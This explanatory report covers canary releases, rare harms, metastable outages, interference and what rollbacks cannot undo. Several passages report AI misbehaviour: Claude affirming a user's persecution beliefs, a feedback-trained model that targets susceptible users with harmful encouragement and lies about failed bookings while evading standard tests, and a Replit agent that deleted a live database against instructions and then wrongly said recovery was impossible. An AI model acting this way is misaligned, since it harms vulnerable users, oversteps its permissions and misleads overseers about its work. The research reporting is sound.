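Microsoft's release of a Windows feature made it possible to test how well such corrections work. For two weeks in December 2022, Microsoft switched the feature on for a random 2.6 percent of the devices in an experiment. In a second, similar group of devices, 4.5 percent of users had turned it on themselves. Young and Dillon (2026), in *Reevaluating Causal Estimation Methods with Data from a Product Release*, found that these volunteers used their devices more often and more intensively than others, and then tried to correct for such differences by comparing volunteers with non-volunteers who had similar devices and habits.

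The corrected estimate matched the experimental result for a general measure of device performance, but not for the event that the feature was designed to influence. The experiment showed that the feature made this event 43 percent less likely, while the best corrected estimate was 54 percent. The correction could do little because the recorded characteristics of users and devices explained almost none of the variation in this outcome. A common robustness check did not reveal the error, because it only tests whether some hidden factor could explain the whole effect. Without the experiment, the models' poor fit would have been the main hint that the 54 percent estimate was wrong.

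Mozilla surveyed beta testers of its Firefox 4 browser to find out which kinds of users were missing. More than 30,000 people replied, about 7 percent of the testers, so the respondents were themselves a self-selected group. Mozilla has also said that, out of respect for privacy, it relies on experiments in pre-release versions because the public version gives only "partial insight". It can therefore learn more about pre-release users, who are less typical, than about users of the public version. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects, lists a Mozilla code repository from September 2019 whose name refers to matching beta and release users, but the entry contains no results.

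### The Windows 10 file deletions of October 2018

Microsoft released a Windows 10 update on 2 October 2018, and users soon reported that it had deleted their files (Segarra, 2018, *Microsoft Suspends Windows 10 Update Rollout After Users Report Deleted Files*). According to Microsoft's *Updated version of Windows 10 October 2018 Update released to Windows Insiders* (2018), only people who clicked "check for updates" could get the update at that point, and the company paused the rollout after two days. It put reported data loss at 1 in 10,000 installations.

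Windows lets users redirect standard folders, such as Documents, to another drive. After an earlier update, people who had done this complained about empty duplicate folders, so Microsoft wrote code to remove them. Combined with another change, this code deleted the original folder even if it still contained files. This harmed people who had redirected a folder and left files in the old one.

At a rate of 1 in 10,000, a canary of 10,000 installations would contain one case on average and have a 37 percent chance of containing none. By the rule of three, Microsoft would need about 30,000 installations for a 95 percent chance of at least one case. The true rate may have been higher, since not everyone who loses a file reports it. It may also have been different among people who wait for updates to arrive automatically.

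Volunteer testers in the Windows Insider program had reported the deletions months earlier, according to bit-tech's *Windows 10 October 2018 Update fixed, Microsoft claims*. The update had also skipped the program's usual final test group. Windows Central's *How a major bug in the Windows 10 October 2018 Update slipped past Microsoft* explains that the testers did not know the cause and wrote only that their files were gone, and that Microsoft mistook this for a different bug. A larger canary group would not have corrected this mistake.

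Microsoft gave the repaired update to the Insiders first. It also added a field to their feedback form for how severe a problem is, so that a few reports of serious harm stand out among many minor complaints.

### A harm in one user in a thousand

Suppose 0.1 percent of users belong to a group in which a new version raises the rate of some harm from 1 to 3 percent, and nothing changes for anyone else. The overall rate rises by

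0.001 × (0.03 − 0.01) = 0.00002,

or 0.002 percentage points. A canary of 10,000 users contains about 10 members of this group. On average, 0.3 of them suffer the harm with the new version, compared with 0.1 with the old one. In 74 percent of such canaries, no member of the group suffers it at all.

The table shows how many people the canary and the control would each need to detect the change, calculated with the sample-size formula for failed requests.

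| What the operators measure | Old rate | New rate | People needed | Group members among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All users, if nobody else suffers the harm | 0.001 percent | 0.003 percent | 800,000 | 800 |
| All users, if 0.1 percent of the others suffer it | 0.101 percent | 0.103 percent | about 41 million | about 41,000 |
| Only members of the group | 1 percent | 3 percent | about 780 | about 780 |

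Measuring the group separately removes the noise from everyone else, but a random canary still needs about 780,000 users to include 780 members of the group. A stratified canary, which takes a chosen number of people from each group, could include those 780 directly.

Either way, about 780 members of the group receive the new version, and about 16 more of them suffer the harm than with the old one. If the operators instead released the new version to 100 million users, it would reach 100,000 members of the group and harm about 2,000 more of them than the old version would.

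This calculation assumes the operators know which group to watch. Tracking more groups raises the risk of a false alarm, just as tracking more metrics does. To track 100 groups and keep the total risk at 5 percent, the operators would need about 1,900 members of each group instead of 780.

### Signs of crisis in conversations with ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates how many users show signs of three kinds of distress each week. Windows Central's *OpenAI's staggering mental health crisis revealed* converted the first estimate to about 560,000 people, using the company's figure of 800 million weekly users. The table converts the other two estimates in the same way and adds figures for a canary of 10,000 weekly users.

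| Sign in conversations | Share of weekly users | Among 800 million | In the canary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07 percent | 560,000 | 7 |
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15 percent | 1.2 million | 15 |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15 percent | 1.2 million | 15 |

The categories overlap, and OpenAI warns that its estimates may change substantially as its methods improve. The estimates describe what people write. They are not diagnoses and do not show that ChatGPT caused the distress.

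At this scale, a canary with 1 percent of users would include about 5,600 people with signs of psychosis or mania, enough for many comparisons, but it is hard to find them and to judge the answers they receive. The signs are so rare that even if a detector were right 99 percent of the time, about 14 of every 15 people it flagged would not have them. When clinicians rated answers for OpenAI, they agreed with one another only 71 to 77 percent of the time.

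OpenAI therefore also tests models on difficult conversations before release, without exposing any users. On more than 1,000 such conversations about mental health, an updated GPT-5 model gave the desired kind of answer 92 percent of the time, compared with 27 percent for the previous version. The share of failures fell from 73 to 8 percent, a reduction of 89 percent, whereas OpenAI estimated a reduction of 65 percent in real traffic. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, the company built the test around cases that its existing models had not handled well, which may explain part of the gap. The old version was bound to score poorly on those cases, so the test probably exaggerates the improvement.

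### Disempowerment in conversations with Claude

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used an automated tool to search 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for "disempowerment potential", meaning the potential to distort a user's beliefs about reality or replace the user's own values and decisions. In some of the conversations it found, Claude confirmed a user's belief that they were being persecuted. In others, Claude wrote complete romantic messages that the user apparently sent unchanged.

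Fewer than 1 in 1,000 conversations showed severe potential for distorted beliefs, and about 1 in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable. The problems were concentrated in subjects such as relationships and health, so an average over all conversations, including those about programming, would understate how common they are in those subjects.

In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. As in the trial of sycophantic advice, ratings could therefore favor a worse version.

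The share of rated conversations with these problems also rose between late 2024 and late 2025, especially after May 2025, around the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. Sharma and colleagues do not attribute the rise to the new models, because the people who submit ratings may also have changed.

### Models that single out susceptible users

Training can also produce a model that behaves badly only with certain people. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained the small model Llama-3-8B-Instruct on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the model acted as a therapist for users tempted by drugs, theft or violence. Most users rewarded sound advice, but a few rewarded encouragement to give in. The model saw short descriptions of the users, which hinted at which kind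 each one was.

Even when only 2 percent of users rewarded encouragement, the model learned to recognize them and encourage their harmful plans, while still giving other users appropriate advice. It scored no worse on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity than before the training, because the tests did not contain the clues that triggered the behavior.

A canary would have great difficulty detecting the harm from such a model, because nothing gets worse for 98 percent of users and the other 2 percent give better ratings than before. Even separate figures for those susceptible users would show them becoming more satisfied.

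Williams and colleagues added safety examples, up to 75 percent of the training data, but this did little to reduce the behavior, though it improved the test scores. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. In a booking service, however, the trained model stopped lying about failed bookings and instead talked users out of booking, which is harder to detect.

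The experiment shows that such targeting can develop but does not measure how often it does. No real people took part, and the researchers chose the settings because they expected harmful behavior there. The main results extended to other models with up to 27 billion parameters.

### Forecasting behavior too rare to appear in a test

A model may give no harmful answers to 1,000 test queries but many to a billion real ones. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate this risk by measuring each query's "elicitation probability", the share of the model's answers that would be harmful if it were asked the same query many times. This probability can be above zero even if the first hundred answers are harmless.

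The method converts each probability into a score,

ψ = −log(−log p).

For the most dangerous queries, this score tends to rise by about the same amount each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Jones and colleagues draw a line through the ten highest scores in a test and extend it to the number of queries they expect after release. In this invented example, the test covers the first two rows and the forecast the other two:

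| Number of queries | Chance of a harmful answer from the most dangerous one |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 100 million |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10 |

The exponent halves at each step, from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁴, 10⁻² and 10⁻¹. The model would look safe after 1,000 queries, but by 100,000 someone would probably have found a query that produces a harmful answer one time in ten.

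The researchers checked such forecasts on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to predict the highest risk among 90,000, 86 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all combinations of test size, release size and model, 72 percent were. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 50), compared with 2.4 for a simpler method. If the 72 percent share and the 1.7 average cover the same forecasts, the 28 percent that missed by more than a factor of ten were off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The method underestimated the risk 34 percent of the time.

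These forecasts depend on the test queries resembling the real ones. Jones and colleagues suggest collecting test queries from earlier use or a small beta test, but they did not study what happens when those queries differ from the real ones. If the beta testers include nobody in a mental health crisis, their queries will not show how the model answers such a person, however far the forecast is extrapolated.

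### Privacy, complaints and who goes first

Operators can stratify a canary by technical characteristics without learning much about anyone. Microsoft could have included enough computers with redirected folders, and it had reason to, because it had written the new code for these users. To include people with signs of psychosis, a company would have to infer their mental state from private conversations and store that information. Sharma and colleagues avoided this by classifying conversations instead of people and examining summaries of groups of conversations. As a result, they could only analyze single conversations and could not follow a person whose beliefs changed over several weeks.

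Complaints require no such classification, but counting them is a poor way to estimate how many people a fault affects. *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (2026) uses defects that have appeared only once to estimate the maximum share of users who will encounter an unknown one. In its classic form, the estimate divides the number of such defects by the number of recorded encounters, so 50 of them in 5,000 encounters would give 1 percent. The calculation works with automatic crash records but not with public bug reports, because filing a report takes effort and people usually report a defect only once, however many of them encounter it. Users who are pleased with harmful advice also have no reason to report it.

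Testing a new version on simulated users puts nobody at risk, so a company can do that first, but simulated users may not behave like real people. Williams and colleagues had to replace their first simulator in one setting because it was not realistic enough. So even after a good result with simulated users, the company still has to decide which real people should receive the new version first.

A company running a stratified canary would deliberately choose people who may be least able to recognize or report harm, and who have probably not agreed to take part in a test. A random canary also exposes some of these people, though not by deliberate choice. OpenAI already redirects some sensitive conversations to safer models, and a company could similarly keep such conversations on the old version during a canary release. This would protect these people but also remove them from the comparison.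 Unless the company later extended the new version to them in small steps, with separate checks, they would first encounter it at full release.

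## Failures that appear only at full scale

Even a perfectly representative canary group can miss a fault that depends on how many machines or users have the new version. In December 2024, a new monitoring configuration caused an outage at OpenAI. OpenAI reports that the configuration had worked in a test cluster because only clusters above a certain size failed. In larger clusters, its requests overloaded the control plane, the central software that manages the machines, and services could no longer look up one another's addresses. Temporary copies of the addresses on each machine hid the problem while the rollout continued.

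Load can grow faster than the number of machines. If each of n machines regularly requests a list of all n, the total data sent grows with n², so a cluster with ten times as many machines sends 100 times as much.

### Stable, vulnerable and failed states

Some overloads continue even after their cause has gone. Nathan Bronson and three colleagues introduced a common framework for these metastable failures in *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (2021). It distinguishes three states:

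- In the stable state, the load is low enough for the service to recover from a temporary overload by itself.
- In the vulnerable state, the service works normally, but a temporary overload can push it into lasting failure.
- In the metastable failure state, the service is overloaded and completes very little useful work, even though the event that started the overload is over.

The event that starts the failure, called the trigger, may be a burst of traffic or a loss of capacity. A sustaining loop then keeps the failure going. For example, slow responses make clients time out and resend their requests, which slows responses further.

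Operators often choose the vulnerable state because it is cheaper. *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a database that can handle 300 requests a second. Adding a cache that answers 90 percent of requests lets the same database support 3,000 a second. Users notice nothing unusual while the cache works, but if it fails, all 3,000 requests a second reach the database.

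### A release that makes a service vulnerable

Suppose a service can handle 1,000 requests a second and receives 700. A new version of the client program retries each failed request twice, while the old version never retries. If f is the share of clients with the new version and every attempt fails, the load is

700 (1 + 2f).

The table also shows how long the service would take to clear a backlog of 5,000 requests if all requests kept failing until the backlog was gone.

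| Clients with the new version | Load if everything fails | Time to clear the backlog |
|---|---|---|
| 0 percent | 700 per second | 17 seconds |
| 1 percent | 714 per second | 17 seconds |
| 10 percent | 840 per second | 31 seconds |
| 20 percent | 980 per second | 250 seconds |
| 25 percent | 1,050 per second | never |
| 100 percent | 2,100 per second | never |

The service becomes vulnerable once about 21 percent of users have the new version, because the load in the second column then exceeds 1,000. Apple's phased release schedule would pass this point on the sixth day, when the share rises from 20 to 50 percent. The health metrics would show no problem, because clients don't retry requests that succeed. The trigger that makes requests fail and starts the retries might not come until months later.

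A brief fault during the canary stage would make the new version look better than the old one. If 10 percent of attempts failed at random, old clients would lose 10 percent of their requests, while new clients, which make up to three attempts, would lose only 0.1³, or 0.1 percent. With 1 percent of clients updated, the retries would add almost nothing to the load.

Recovery time is a better warning sign. At 10 percent, the service already needs almost twice as long to clear the backlog as before the release. Operators who deliberately caused a short overload at each stage could detect the slower recovery before the service became vulnerable.

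### Metastable failures in outage reports

Huang and colleagues looked for metastable failures by searching hundreds of public incident reports for temporary triggers, sustaining loops and typical remedies such as cutting the load. They found 21 cases, some of them only plausible because the reports lack detail, and added one from inside Twitter, making 22 at 11 organizations. At least 4 of 15 major AWS outages over a decade were metastable failures.

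The metastable failures in the sample lasted from about ten minutes to more than three days, most commonly 4 to 10 hours. About 45 percent of the triggers were either engineers' errors, such as faulty releases, or older, unnoticed bugs. Load spikes contributed to about 35 percent of the incidents, and 45 percent had more than one trigger. Retries sustained more than half of the failures. The sample consists mostly of outages serious enough for a public report, so it does not show how often metastable failures occur or how severe they usually are.

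In July 2021, Azure engineers rushed out faulty code on the Friday before a holiday weekend. The code increased processor use, but low holiday traffic may have kept the release checks from detecting it. When normal traffic returned, the service could not keep up, causing an outage of almost eight hours.

Repairs can also make the next failure worse. After an overload in 2013, Spotify's engineers added detailed logging to the code that handles failed requests. In a later overload, the logging made each retry use more resources. A canary in a healthy service rarely runs such code, so the canary can reveal little about the resources it uses. After AWS's SimpleDB database failed in 2014, engineers decided that its servers should keep retrying instead of giving up. About a year later, persistent retries sustained a similar outage of DynamoDB, another AWS database.

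### Laboratory reproductions

To study such failures under controlled conditions, Huang and colleagues built three small applications. In one, a client sent requests to a MongoDB database on three servers, waited up to three seconds for each answer and retried up to four times. The researchers then cut the main server's processing power for a few seconds.

| Requests per second | Cut in processing power | Duration | Result |
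|---|---|---|---|
| 6,200 | 78 percent | 10 seconds | recovered |
| 6,200 | 80 percent | 10 seconds | did not recover |
| 6,200 | 80 percent | 9 seconds | recovered |
| 4,200 | 80 percent | 10 seconds | recovered |

In the run that failed, the client's attempts rose to about 20,000 a second, while successful requests fell to about 600. The database had not recovered when the run ended at 500 seconds. A service that survives one short fault may therefore fail during another that lasts a second longer.

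Another application used a cache in front of a database. At low load, the application recovered even after the researchers emptied the whole cache, as the framework predicts for a stable system. At higher loads, losing only part of the cache was enough to stop it from refilling, because database requests timed out before their results could be stored.

### When a rollback ends the overload

A rollback may remove the trigger without ending the overload. The overload ends if the rollback breaks the loop sustaining it or restores enough capacity for the remaining load.

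Suppose all clients in the retry example have the new version, and a faulty server release then halves the service's capacity to 500 requests a second. Requests begin to fail, and retries raise the load to 2,100. Rolling back the server release restores the capacity to 1,000, but the overload continues. Returning the clients to the old version would reduce the load to 700 and end the failure, but the operator cannot quickly replace an app already installed on people's phones.

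The operator can instead turn away 70 percent of users before their requests reach the servers. At most 0.3 × 2,100 = 630 requests a second then arrive, so the service can clear its backlog. When requests succeed again, the retries stop and the operator can gradually readmit the other users. Huang and colleagues found that operators cut the load in more than half of the incidents. Adding capacity can also work, but here the service would need more than twice its normal capacity.

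Rolling back the server release very early might prevent the retries from building up. But Google's canary service collects at least five minutes of data before it returns a result, and in the MongoDB experiment a one-second difference changed the outcome.

Reducing the load also works only if the reduction is large enough. During a load test at Twitter, operators reduced traffic to its level before the test, but requests kept failing because the backlog filled the servers' memory and the programs spent much of their time on garbage collection, the automatic freeing of unused memory. The service recovered only after a restart.

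Servers that run AI agents can have a similar problem. They cache the work already done on each agent's conversation to avoid repeating it at every step. *Bursts That Outlast Themselves* (2026) studies slowdowns that persist after a burst of such work. In its experiments, limiting new sessions alone did not always end the overload, but temporarily pausing active sessions did in some of the remaining cases.

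### Two Azure outages in September 2026

The Azure gateway outage of 30 September 2026 began when many paused gateway updates resumed within a short time, so the rollout itself created the load. An earlier release had made the shared regional control services slower at processing the gateways' configuration requests. According to Microsoft, the two changes together overwhelmed those services, and the outage affected at least 33 regions.

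Engineers paused the updates at 21:45 UTC, but the problem continued. Shifting traffic elsewhere helped only temporarily, and attempts to add capacity ran into problems with other services. At 01:15 they began rolling back the earlier release, first in one region and then in the others. The disruption ended an hour later.

Microsoft does not call this a metastable failure. The overload outlasted the pause by four and a half hours, which would fit a sustaining loop, but it would also fit the simpler explanation that the control services had become too slow for the requests still arriving. Like the load-balancing change that widened a Claude bug in 2025, the gateway update exposed a weakness that another change had introduced, so an automatic system that reversed only the latest change would have reversed the wrong one.

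An outage of Azure's OpenAI service in Sweden the day before was more clearly self-sustaining. A planned release emptied a service's caches during peak hours, and traffic to a backend service rose to about 20 times its normal level. The backend ran out of network connections, so its instances could not reach their database. Their health check required a database connection, so the system automatically restarted them. The restarts left fewer instances to handle requests, while clients' retries increased the number of requests.

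Engineers tried adding instances, processing power and memory, without success. After more than five hours, they changed the health check so that it no longer depended on the database connection, and the service recovered within 18 minutes. They identified the release behind the surge about half an hour later. Rolling it back would probably not have ended the outage, because the caches were already empty and the restart loop was running.

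### Predicting vulnerability before a release

In 2021, Bronson and his colleagues considered protection against unknown metastable failures an open problem. Engineers have since developed tools that look for dangerous settings in advance.

Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Metastable Failures*, simulated a server that can handle 10 requests a second and normally receives 5. Its clients wait five seconds for an answer and retry up to five times. When traffic rose to 15 requests a second for ten minutes and then returned to 5, the service recovered if its queue could hold 35 requests. With room for 150, it was still overloaded half an hour later. The last request in a full queue of 35 waits 3.5 seconds, but in a full queue of 150 it waits about 15 seconds, long after its client has stopped waiting.

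The team first uses a simple mathematical model, which can identify dangerous settings within seconds. It then checks these settings in simulations and on an imitation service before engineers test the real one. The methods do not give identical results. After the surge, the share of requests that were retries was 20 percent higher on the imitation service than in the simulation. The team has found simple models sufficient for various AWS services, but it had simulated at most three dependent services together.

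Operators can also use models to estimate how far they need to cut the load. *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (Alvaro, Isaacs and colleagues, 2025) studies a server with the same capacity that receives 9.5 requests a second and whose clients retry three times. After a spike, its queue stayed full for at least ten minutes. Reducing arrivals to 8 a second led to a quick recovery in the simulation.

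Huang and colleagues calculate a load at which recovery is certain by dividing the normal capacity by the largest possible amplification, which gives 10 / 4 = 2.5 requests a second for this server. The server recovered at 8, so the formula gives a cautious limit rather than the exact tipping point. Similarly, a service above the 21 percent limit in the earlier retry example can fail, but not every trigger will make it fail.

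Changing how a service handles retries may remove the danger. In *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures*, Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues (2026) argue that overload is a symptom of a cycle in which each component disturbs another by trying to restore its own normal state. In their model of a retry storm, making clients wait longer before each further retry eliminates the failure. They consider it better to process new requests before retries, because this avoids the extra delay.

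In another reported case, a metastable failure on a gaming platform made the number of active servers repeatedly rise and fall. Operators who watched only for slow or failed requests could miss such a failure.

Retries multiply when services depend on one another. If three layers of services each try a failed request three times, the service that the last layer calls can receive 3³ = 27 attempts for a single user action. *Retry Amplification in Distributed Systems* (2026) examined retry rules in 200 open-source Python projects and simulated their effects. When failures were correlated, standard rules reduced the success rate by a quarter, while rules that adjusted the retry limit to the state of the system preserved the success rate.

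### When canary and control affect each other

A canary comparison assumes that one group's version does not affect the other group. When it does, statisticians speak of interference. Let Y(v, p) be the average result for users of version v when a share p of all users has the new version. The canary comparison measures

Y(new, p) − Y(old, p),

but the effect of a full release is

Y(new, 1) − Y(old, 0).

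The two can differ greatly if the groups share a database. Suppose a database can handle 1,000 queries a second and receives 600. The new version doubles each user's queries, but the additional ones run in the background and nobody waits for them. In a simple model of a queue, the average response time in seconds is

1 / (1,000 − 600(1 + p)).

Latency is 2.5 milliseconds before the release, 2.9 at 10 percent rollout and 10 at 50 percent. Above 67 percent, the queue grows without limit. The canary and the control are equally slow at every stage, so comparing their latency does not reveal the fault. Operators could find it at 1 percent by counting queries per user, because the canary already sends twice as many as the control.

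In a shared market, interference can create an apparent benefit. Suppose 10,000 customers compete for 5,000 delivery slots, so half of them get one. A new, faster version of the app makes a customer twice as likely to get a slot as someone using the old version. If 1,000 customers have the new version, about 91 percent of them get a slot, compared with 45 percent of the others. Once everyone has it, half of the customers get a slot, as before.

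Operators can reduce interference by releasing the new version to a whole region with its own database or market. AWS's regional waves do this for anything the regions do not share. However, operators are then comparing a few regions instead of many users, and a small region may still be too small for the fault to appear.

### Many users with the same advice

An AI assistant can cause interference by giving many people the same advice. In an invented example, 10,000 drivers use a main road, which always takes 30 minutes. A side road takes 20 minutes, plus one minute for every 200 cars. A new version of the assistant recommends the side road to everyone who asks. If 1 percent of the drivers have this version and follow the advice, their trip takes 20.5 minutes. If all 10,000 follow it, the trip takes 70 minutes. The canary shows trips getting 9.5 minutes shorter, although a full release would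 make every driver's trip 40 minutes longer.

A canary's average error rate does not reveal the risk that many users will be affected by the same mistake at once. Suppose 1,000 companies each have a 1 percent chance of receiving wrong advice on a tax rule. If they ask independent advisers, about ten of them will usually get wrong advice. If they all rely on one model that gives everyone the same answer, there is a 99 percent chance that none will and a 1 percent chance that all 1,000 will. The average is ten in both cases. The risk matters most where simultaneous mistakes do more damage than the same number spread over time, for example if all the companies need the same scarce help.

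### Many interacting agents

AI agents may exchange messages, compete for resources or change the same files. If a share p of them runs the new version and they meet at random, both agents run it in p² of encounters between two agents. At 1 percent, this is one encounter in 10,000. If a harmful behavior requires three agents with the new version, it can occur in only p³ of groups of three, or one in a million. A canary can therefore include many agents and still provide little evidence about how agents with the new version behave together.

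A company can test for some of these effects before release by running many copies of the new version together. Every encounter in the test is then between new versions, which would rarely meet in a canary. The copies still need realistic tasks, tools and shared resources, because agents with nothing to compete for may behave differently from agents that have to share a limited budget.

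## What going back to the old version does not undo

A rollback changes which version handles the next request, but it does not undo what the faulty version has already saved, sent or told people. Operators can later reverse some of these effects and offset others. They can limit the rest only through precautions taken before the release.

### Data that the old version cannot read

If a new version of a service starts compressing the records it saves and the old version can't decompress them, the service won't be able to read those records after a rollback. According to Amazon's *Ensuring rollback safety during deployments*, the most common reason a team cannot roll back is a change of protocol, the agreed format in which programs store or exchange data.

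Even a small canary can leave a lot of unreadable data. If a service saves 1,000 records a second and the canary handles 5 percent of them, after an hour it will have saved

1,000 × 0.05 × 3,600 = 180,000

records in the new form. Before the rollback, the canary itself could still read them. Afterwards, no server can.

Some protocol changes are hard to recognize. In another of Amazon's examples, two servers send each other a signal every five seconds to show that they are still working, and each closes the connection if no signal arrives in time. If a new version sends the signal every ten seconds, servers still running the old version will close their connections to it. This causes failures during both the release and the rollback, because both versions are in service at those times.

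Amazon's remedy is to split the change into two releases. In its main example, developers want to switch a service's stored data from the XML format to JSON.

| Version | Reads | Writes | Can the team go back? |
|---|---|---|---|
| V1 (original) | XML | XML | – |
| V2 ("Prepare") | XML and JSON | XML | yes, to V1 |
| V3 ("Activate") | XML and JSON | JSON | yes, to V2, but not to V1 |

The team proceeds in five steps:

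1. It releases V2, which changes nothing in the stored data. If V2 is faulty, the team can return to V1, because no JSON exists yet.
2. It checks that every server has V2. Many release tools report success once a minimum number of servers are healthy, but a single server still running V1 would fail when it met its first JSON record.
3. It waits, usually for a few days, to make sure that it will not need V1 again.
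4. It releases V3, which writes JSON. If V3 is faulty, the team returns to V2, which can read everything V3 has written.
5. It rewrites the old XML data as JSON, which Amazon calls backfilling. Only then can it remove the code that reads XML.

Amazon also tests rolling back before a release. Engineers install the new version on about half of the servers in a test environment, then on all of them, and then return to the old version in the same stages. Each stage lasts long enough for every regular job to run at least once. In one earlier test environment, each service had only one server, so two versions never ran side by side. A change that passed all its tests there caused errors in the live service.

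Restoring a backup of the data can do more damage than the fault. Suppose an online shop receives 1,000 orders an hour and a new version records 2 percent of them incorrectly. After three hours, restoring the database to its state before the release would remove 60 incorrect orders and 2,940 correct ones.

### Restoring a model and everything around it

An AI system depends on more stored parts than its program code. Alenezi (2026), in *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems*, describes its behavior as a function B(c) of the configuration

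c = (k, d, f, θ, p, e),

where k is the code, d the data, f the definitions of the features calculated from the data, θ the model's weights, p the prompts and e the environment in which the system runs. To reproduce earlier behavior, a company has to restore all six. If it restores only the weights, it may create a combination that nobody has tested:

- Engineers may have rewritten the system prompt to make a talkative new model brief. With the same prompt, the old model may leave out necessary information.
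- Many chatbots search an index of documents that stores each text as a list of numbers calculated by a separate model. If the release replaced that model and rebuilt the index, restoring only the old model makes the system compare numbers that no longer correspond.
- A fraud detector may have learned from customers' average spending over 30 days. If the release changed this feature to a seven-day average under the same name, the old detector will misinterpret it.

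A rollback can therefore pass its health checks and still leave the service giving worse answers. A company can avoid this by storing the parts together as one version and testing them as a set.

AI agents, which use a language model to carry out tasks with tools such as email or a database, also keep memories of earlier work. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (Lonkar, 2026) therefore counts memory as part of an agent's configuration, along with its tools and the logic that coordinates them. If a faulty version has saved false notes about a customer, the old version will read them after the rollback. Deleting all recent memories would remove the false notes, but also the correct ones.

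### Why a sent message is different

A company can restore its own data with some effort, but it cannot restore the outside world. Elnozahy, Alvisi and colleagues write in *A Survey of Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems* that the outside world cannot be relied on to roll back. For example, a printer cannot take back a printed character, and a cash machine cannot recover money it has paid out.

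Suppose a bank's computer crashes just after a cash machine has paid out $100 and restarts from an earlier saved state. The customer has the money, but the account still shows the full balance. To prevent this, the system must make sure, before the machine pays out, that it can recover the state in which it ordered the payment, whatever fails later. Computer scientists call this the output commit problem. The usual solutions delay each output slightly while the system saves the necessary information.

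These solutions protect a system from forgetting a correct output, but not from producing a wrong one. A faulty release might pay out $1,000 instead of $100 and record the payment accurately.

If a program is rolled back to a state from before it sent a message, the program that received the message must also be rolled back, or its records will include a message that the sender has no record of sending. If the programs saved their states without coordination, these rollbacks can spread until all of them have to restart from the beginning. Engineers can coordinate saved states within one company, but they cannot make a customer or another company roll back too.

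They can, however, hold messages for a while before sending them. If a faulty version produces r messages an hour, the system holds each for h hours, and operators stop the version after t hours, the number that has left is

r × max(0, t − h).

If a system produces 600 messages an hour and a fault is discovered after three hours, 1,800 messages will have gone out if there is no holding period. Holding each message for one hour reduces that to 1,200, and holding each for four hours reduces it to zero. Correct messages are delayed too, so this method suits a newsletter better than a password reset.

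### Compensation

If an action has already taken effect, another action may offset it. Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *Sagas*, developed this idea for database tasks that take hours or days, during which other users need the same data. They divide a long task, which they call a saga, into smaller transactions T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ and give each one that may need undoing a compensating transaction C. The database then guarantees that it will either complete the whole sequence or run

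T₁, T₂, …, Tⱼ, Cⱼ, …, C₂, C₁,

which compensates for the completed steps in reverse order.

Compensation undoes a saga's own change without restoring the earlier state. Suppose an airline has sold 50 seats on a flight when a saga reserves one more, and other customers then reserve three. If the saga fails, its compensating transaction has to subtract one from 54, leaving 53. Resetting the number to 50 would lose the other customers' three reservations.

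Other people may also have reacted in the meantime. A customer who saw a full flight may have booked with another airline and will not come back when a seat opens up. Garcia-Molina and Salem make no attempt to notify those who saw the results before the compensation. *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions* guarantees only a consistent state, which may differ from the one the database would have reached without the original action.

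Some actions are harder to compensate for. Garcia-Molina and Salem suggest sending a second letter to explain a mistaken first one, and asking the bank to stop payment on a check. They acknowledge that there may be no way to undo a transaction that fires a missile. A compensating program can also have a bug that leaves the system unable to finish or cancel the task. For that case, they suggest writing an alternative program in advance or having a person make the repair.

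### Rewind, repair and replay

Compensation requires someone to know which actions were wrong. Brown and Patterson (2003), in *Undo for Operators*, describe a tool for an email server that can recover even when the operator does not know how far the damage has spread. It works in three steps:

1. Rewind: The tool restores the whole server, including its operating system, from a copy made before the fault.
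2. Repair: The operator corrects the fault, for example by changing a spam filter or removing a bad update.
3. Replay: The tool repeats everything that users and incoming mail have asked the server to do since that copy.

The tool records these requests before they reach the email server, so a faulty server cannot corrupt the record. It stores what a user wanted, such as "delete this message", rather than what the server did, so the repaired server can carry out the request correctly.

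Replay may change a message that a user has already read, or a repaired spam filter might remove it. The tool compares the replayed results with what users saw the first time and ignores differences in anything nobody had seen. If a message that a user has read changes or disappears, the tool puts an explanation in the mailbox. If the user deleted a message after reading it and replay changes its content, the tool can cancel the deletion, because the user's reason for deleting it may no longer apply.

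During replay, the tool doesn't deliver a message if the sender has already learned that it failed, because the sender may have written again or telephoned. To leave time for repairs, the tool normally waits four hours before sending the final failure notice, but it immediately sends a notice that it will keep trying.

Brown and Patterson tested the tool with 10,000 simulated users. It added about half a second to a typical mail-reading session, and a 120-gigabyte disk could hold about three weeks of records. Rewinding took almost ten minutes. The tool replayed requests about 1.3 times as fast as they had arrived at peak load, so half an hour of requests would take about 23 minutes. In a study with human participants, Brown, Chung and colleagues (2004) found that the tool made the service more dependable, but they also found weaknesses in the tool's behavior.

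The tool works because the server mainly receives and stores mail for its own users. Brown and Patterson explicitly did not try to "unsend" email that had gone out over the internet.

### When an AI agent has acted

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin was building an application with an AI agent from Replit, a programming tools company, when the agent deleted his live database. The database held records of more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies. Lemkin reported that he had told the agent not to make any changes. The agent told him a rollback was impossible, but he tried one and recovered the data.

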